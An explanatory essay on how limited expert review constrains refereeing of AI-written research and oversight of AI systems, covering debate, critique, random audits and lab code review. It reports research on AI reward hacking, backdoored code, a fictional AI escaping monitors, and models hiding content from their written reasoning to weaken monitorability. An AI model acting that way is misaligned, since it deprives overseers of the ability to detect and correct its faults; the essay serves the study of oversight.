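Open-source projects face a similar problem with strangers who report security flaws. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began paying for such reports in April 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) counts 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, ended the payments on January 31, 2026, after a flood of worthless reports, many of them AI-generated.

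The rewards averaged about $1,150 per confirmed flaw, so even a report with a 2 percent chance of being right had an expected value of $23 to its sender, which is good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot. Removing the reward removes this incentive, but it also takes an expected $575 from a skilled researcher who would have spent a week on a report with an even chance of being right. Banning AI instead would also have lost good reports, since Anthropic's Mythos later found a real flaw in curl.

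A refundable deposit, forfeited if the report is invalid, would separate the two kinds of sender better, much as First Proof's penalty for wrong answers does. With a reward of $1,150, a $60 deposit would discourage reports with less than a 5 percent chance of being right. But even a small deposit might deter a student who had found a real flaw, and the project would have to settle disputes about refunds. Whether curl made the right choice depends on how many confirmed flaws it now receives reports of and how many worthless reports it avoids.

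### When the author is an AI laboratory

Conference rules do little to constrain a company that publishes on its own website. Under STOC's limit, OpenAI would have needed at least 145 authors to submit its 722 manuscripts from October. But it didn't need a conference to get attention, and it decided for itself how much checking and explanation to provide. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the company released the results on the recommendation of its own advisory group of distinguished mathematicians, when almost no human had understood any of the proofs.

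One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. Gasarch wonders why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Someone would still have to check the new version, but OpenAI could have paid for that before the release instead of leaving it to readers.

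Alper and colleagues insist that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review, but they acknowledge that mathematicians have no recognized role in companies' decisions. Having companies pay for refereeing might work better than appealing to them. At the grading cost estimated earlier for First Proof, refereeing all the manuscripts would cost about $480,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. An independent body would have to choose the referees and publish every report, including unfavorable ones, or the company could pick lenient reviewers. The payments would not create more experts, so the company should also release papers no faster than the referees can read them.

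### How to judge STOC's experiment

STOC will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, and authors will present the accepted papers in June. Since the submissions are public, outsiders can investigate some of the results.

| What to measure | Result in favor of the rules | Result against them |
|---|---|---|
| Papers withdrawn for lack of a video | Many, mostly weak | Few, or many that later prove important |
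| Authors with exactly five papers | Many, who held back weaker work | Hardly any |
| Reviewers' scores before and after watching | Scores fall when authors don't understand their paper | Scores don't change, or fall mainly for inexperienced speakers |
| First-time authors' acceptance rate | About the same as for equally good papers by others | Lower |
| Questions after the talks in June | Speakers can answer them | Many speakers can't |

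Submission totals are weak evidence either way. Submissions to STOC more than doubled, while those to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50 and 66 percent. But STOC's deadline came later, a month after OpenAI's release, when authors had better AI systems and new results to build on.

STOC also introduced all its rules at once, so nobody could tell from a good outcome which of them had worked. One likely candidate, though among the least discussed, is the rule that lets the committee reject a paper without full review if the first 10 to 12 pages don't explain the main ideas clearly. This saves reviewers' time even if nobody watches a video. To measure what the videos add, the committee could ask a random half of reviewers to watch them and compare how long the two halves take and how many errors they find.

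FOCS, the other leading general conference in the field, could provide a comparison. Its organizers are asking researchers how its 2027 review process should change, in a survey open until January 4 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026, *FOCS community survey*). If FOCS adopted the video requirement without the limit on papers, or the limit without the videos, researchers could learn more about each rule by comparing the two conferences than from STOC's results alone.

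## What limited expert review means for overseeing AI

Overseeing AI systems is a much larger job than refereeing a batch of papers they wrote. A company needs human judgment both to train such a system and to check what it does afterward. During training, people, or models trained on people's ratings, score the system's answers, and the system learns to produce whatever scores well. A mistake that people make regularly during training therefore has wider effects than a referee's mistake on one paper, because the system learns to repeat whatever fooled them.

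### Training a system on a few human judgments

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues asked how to train a system when accurate human feedback is too expensive to give every time. A cleaning robot, for example, would learn best if someone spent hours inspecting each office. Checking for visible dirt with a camera costs much less, but the robot could pass that check by sweeping the dirt under a rug.

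The main suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was that people evaluate only a small fraction of what a system does, and that the system learn from those cases how to handle the rest. The paper proposed trying this first on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. It also suggested that people could give rough hints about many decisions at once, or supervise one system that assigned tasks to others.

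When expert review capacity is the limit, a person with enough time could still tell good work from bad. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, considered systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. They gave people an unreliable chatbot and asked them to answer exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. People using the chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. The researchers could tell who was right because specialists can answer such questions, but nobody could mark the answers to questions that no expert can answer.

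### What the person judges under each method

Several methods replace a large judging job with a smaller one. Each still needs a person who is fit to do the smaller job.

| Method | What the person finally judges | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Which of two AI systems is defending the right answer | The knowledge to check the disputed point, and a willingness to change their mind |
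| AI critique | Whether the faults an AI system reports are real and serious | The knowledge to check each fault, and enough attention to notice what the critic left out |
| Task splitting | Small parts of a task, or the work of AI assistants on those parts | Competence in each part, and time for many small judgments |
| Proof against a specification | Whether the specification says what people want | Knowledge of both the subject and the formal language, and independence from whoever wrote the specification |

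Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the total of a million payments. The one defending the wrong total must give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the subtotals add up to its total, at least one of them must be wrong, and its opponent picks a half with a wrong subtotal. They then repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds only one payment is left, so the judge has checked 20 additions and looked up one number. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work as the number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect, and proves that very few are enough even for some highly complex problems.

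The proof doesn't ensure that the judge can understand those few bits, and many disputes can't be settled by looking up a number. Debate can also fail if the honest system detects that an argument is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this kind of argument obfuscated, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work on the conditions under which debate can withstand it.

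AI critique is simpler. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about that answer. A person who receives five criticisms has only five things to check, but may miss a sixth fault that the critic didn't mention.

Task splitting can build on itself. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one version, recursive reward modeling, in which people train a model to predict their preferences and that model helps give feedback to a more capable one. Small errors can add up. If a task has 50 parts and each judgment has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is only about 61 percent. Someone must also notice when two parts that look sound separately contradict each other.

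Miranda's proposal, in which people check the question and a machine checks the answer, requires the fewest human judgments but only works for questions that people can state formally. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) concludes that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using any scalable oversight method in production.

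### Debates with human judges

The most recent evidence from experiments with people is about debate. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few non-specialists know about. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read arguments from two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

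Judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent after it. In a comparison group, where a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements, possibly the false one, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The debate clearly changed minds, but the evidence that it made people reliable is much weaker. The percentages match a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up with the right answer. Guessing, with a 50 percent chance of being right on each answer, would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the comparison group, so it had more room to improve. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related topic after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the rise was not statistically significant.

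A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best human result, but voting requires many reviewers. If each judge is right 57.6 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a simple majority of seven is right about 66 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent would take more than 100 judges. Judges who share a misconception would do worse. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority adopted the right one, while the reverse was true in diverse panels.

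Debate also did better in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 percent accurate after debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges.

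Carro and colleagues found that debate was less dependable for AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Even before reading the debates, both models were far more accurate than the people. A company that cared only about accuracy on such questions would use the models. A company might still keep human judges in case the models share the debaters' mistakes, or because the question depends on what people want.

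Companies can also use debate to train models without a person judging each debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. This led to less reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the grading, than ordinary training on AI feedback. Carro and colleagues cite another study in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Instead of judging the debates themselves, experts in such a system would have to find out when the AI judge was wrong.

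### When the overseer is less capable

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has rating G in a particular game and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer has a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally rated opponent. The chance falls to 36 percent when the opponent is rated 100 points higher, 24 percent at 200 points and 9 percent at 400.

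AI models played both sides in four games. In Mafia, villagers tried to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge tried to pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a malicious function in a program and another looked for it. In Wargames, a monitor tried to stop a fictional AI system from escaping. Engels and colleagues estimated how skill at each game depended on general ability.

They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which oversaw a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the chances multiply. Four steps that each have a 90 percent chance of success would all succeed about 66 percent of the time. Several small steps work better than one large one in games that favor the overseer, but extra steps add chances to fail when the game favors the opponent.

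| Game | Chance of successful oversight when the final system is 400 points ahead in general ability |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge who guesses at random picks the right side half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. More encouragingly, judges in one set of debates did better when they were more capable, and more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. This is a reason to use the best available judges for human oversight, although they are also the scarcest.

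The figures are poor forecasts for real systems. The games are simple, no people took part, and the models are from 2025 or earlier and deceived only because the researchers told them to. But human experts don't become more capable with each new model release, so the gap between them and the systems they oversee will widen unless they get better tools.

### What a random audit can find

Experts can avoid judging everything by checking a random sample. If a fraction p of a system's actions are bad and a reviewer notices a fraction d of the bad ones, the chance of noticing at least one in n checks is

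1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

When bad actions are rare, reviewers must check about 3/(p × d) randomly chosen actions to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one bad one, where p is the share of actions that are bad and d is the chance that a reviewer notices a bad action when checking it. If 1 percent of actions are bad and reviewers notice every bad one they check, they need about 300 checks. If they notice only a third, they need about 900.

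| Bad actions | Checks needed if reviewers notice all of them | Checks needed if they notice a third |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 90,000 |

At five minutes per check, 900 checks take one person 75 hours, and 90,000 take about four years of work. The lower rows are probably too optimistic, because people tend to notice a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. The catch rate of one in three may also be optimistic. If reviewers caught only 13.6 percent, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, they would need about 2,200 checks to find a 1 percent problem.

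The number of checks a random audit needs hardly depends on how much the system does, so 900 checks are about as informative for ten million actions as for a hundred thousand. A few experts could therefore keep auditing a system as its output grew.

But measuring bad actions doesn't prevent them. If a system takes a million actions a day and 1 percent are bad, reviewers who check 900 actions and recognize a third of the bad ones they see will find about three and miss the other 9,997. Finding those three is useful only if the company can trace them to a common cause and fix it, or is willing to switch the system off.

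### Why averages miss the worst faults

An average fault rate counts a spelling mistake and a deleted database equally. Suppose 1 percent of an AI agent's actions cause $10 of damage each, and one in 100,000 causes $1 million. The large faults are 1,000 times rarer but do 100 times as much damage overall, an average of $10 per action compared with 10 cents. Even reviewers who never miss a fault would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen actions to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one large fault.

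Faults may also depend on circumstances that the sample doesn't include. If a payroll agent makes a mistake only on February 29, an audit of its actions in 2027 won't reveal it, because 2027 isn't a leap year. Checking more actions from that year wouldn't help, and a record of thousands of correct actions could make people too confident.

The formula does not hold for deliberately hidden faults, because it assumes that reviewers are equally likely to notice every bad action. A system that chose its bad actions to look harmless could bring d close to zero, and no practical number of checks would then be enough. Auditors would need other evidence, such as tests in unusual conditions, to learn about these faults.

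### How far the lessons from proofs and code apply

Outside mathematics and programming, oversight is harder in three ways.

Most of the behavior people want from AI has no agreed specification. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says even though no one has proved it, but people don't agree on how an assistant should advise someone considering leaving a marriage. Reviewers can disagree even on simple approvals. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk labeled the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Simulated reviewers are only a stand-in for people, but real experts would also have to decide whose standard to apply.

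Training can also turn a gap in reviewers' judgment into a habit in the model. Suppose reviewers approve 70 percent of answers in which a model admits uncertainty and 80 percent of confident guesses that they can't check. Training on those approvals rewards guessing, even if every reviewer wants honesty. A few better-informed reviewers would help more than ten times as many reviewers with the same weakness, who would just measure the wrong preference more precisely.

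Finally, mistakes in AI advice may never be discovered. Someone can find a counterexample to a false theorem, and a faulty program can crash, but a person who receives slightly biased financial advice may never learn what better advice would have been. Companies then can't use later failures to judge how good their reviewers were. They can partly make up for this by planting errors for reviewers to find, provided they know what kinds of error to plant.

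### How laboratories review AI-written work

AI companies face the shortage of reviewers in their own development work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer went from merging 100 lines a day to 800, a reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need two hours a day instead of 15 minutes. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

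At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it can merge. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found about a third of the bugs that had gone on to cause incidents on the company's website. Those bugs had escaped the company's earlier checks, so catching a third of them is an improvement. But the figure doesn't account for false alarms, and it isn't the reviewer's success rate on all bugs.

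Anthropic also let Claude agents run a research project on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so despite the very high score, people still had to find out whether the result was useful where they needed it.

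In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added figures on how well people oversee AI agents and announced plans to give outside evaluators access to the company's systems. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. They point out that the person can supervise and approve the work without understanding it, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what AI produces.

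Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, describing the problem in his own work: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." This is one person's account and doesn't establish how OpenAI reviews its most important code.

Bodkin and colleagues studied 224 organizations with open-source AI projects and compared early 2024 with spring 2026. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but their comments per line fell to 46 percent of the earlier rate on those changes and to 36 percent on changes made with AI. The median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183 percent. If people had written the same number of comments on about 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35 percent. The data therefore roughly fit a fixed supply of human attention, although AI-written code may also contain more routine lines that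 need no comment.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

Reviewers can often save time by reading the reasoning that an AI system writes down as it works. If an agent deletes a file, its notes may explain why. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned that such evidence is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

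One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at following researchers' instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

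The institute still considers monitoring useful. But a reviewer who can't read a system's reasoning has to infer it from the system's actions, which takes more time and expertise. If this trend continues, each review will take more expert time while AI systems produce more to review.

### Where to spend expert time

Laws on AI already depend on capable overseers being available. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't clearly specify how much they must understand. A company could design a system to meet this requirement and still fail to find enough people who can judge the system's work.

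Suppose a company's AI agents make 100,000 changes a month and it has 1,000 hours of expert time in that month. If each change takes 20 minutes to review, the experts could review 3,000 changes, or 3 percent.

If experts spend 20 hours on a specification that governs 10,000 changes, they spend about seven seconds per change. This is the most efficient option for using their time, provided that people can say exactly what they want and a machine can check it. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) extends the idea to decisions that nobody can formalize. People would approve lasting design choices, which are rare, and leave most individual changes to automatic checks.

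Reviewers can find a bad change with fewer checks by focusing on high-risk cases. If 1 percent of all changes are bad, and 80 percent of the bad ones are in a high-risk group that makes up 5 percent of all changes, then 16 percent of the changes in that group are bad. Reviewers who notice a third of the bad changes they check would need about 55 checks in that group for a 95 percent chance of finding one, compared with about 900 checks of changes picked at random from the total.

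Reserving expert review for risky cases depends on recognizing them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, an automated guard sorting 125 difficult actions had to send almost all of them to a person to avoid missing any dangerous ones. Companies could also choose AI systems that are better at identifying their own doubtful work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but 29.6 percent of the other's. Over 100,000 tasks, the difference would be 9,600 reviews.

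**Audits of AI reviewers.** An AI reviewer can read all 100,000 changes while experts check a sample of its verdicts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out when this is cheaper than having people check a random sample of the changes directly. To estimate a fault rate θ with a standard error τ, direct checking takes

θ(1 − θ)/τ²

human judgments. For a fault rate of 1 percent and a standard error of half a percentage point, that is about 400.

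The simplest alternative is for people to use their sample to correct the AI reviewer's count. The number of human judgments they need then depends on how often the AI reviewer is wrong. About 200 are enough if it misjudges 0.5 percent of changes, but if it misjudges 2 percent, people need about 800, which is more than they would need if they ignored its verdicts. An AI reviewer that seems highly accurate can therefore be of little use for estimating how often rare faults occur, although it may still help people find them.

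Experts could also audit the people responsible for AI-written work. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question a team about a randomly chosen piece of its research, without letting the team use AI to answer. Work on that piece would stop if nobody on the team understood it well enough. A 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure would take 17 audits if a quarter of all pieces would fail, and 90 audits if only 5 percent would. No laboratory has tried this yet, and the auditors would need to be experts too.

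A company can also delay deployment until its experts catch up. If the system is useful and safe, delay sacrifices more benefit than the other options, but it requires no agreed specification or reliable way to pick out risky cases. It makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse or when audits keep finding serious faults.

Delaying releases lets experts review a larger share of changes only if agents also make fewer changes each month. If the company in the example releases every two months instead of every month while its agents keep making 100,000 changes a month, experts will have twice as many hours for twice as many changes and can still read only 3 percent. If it also halves the number of changes its agents make each month, they can read 6 percent.
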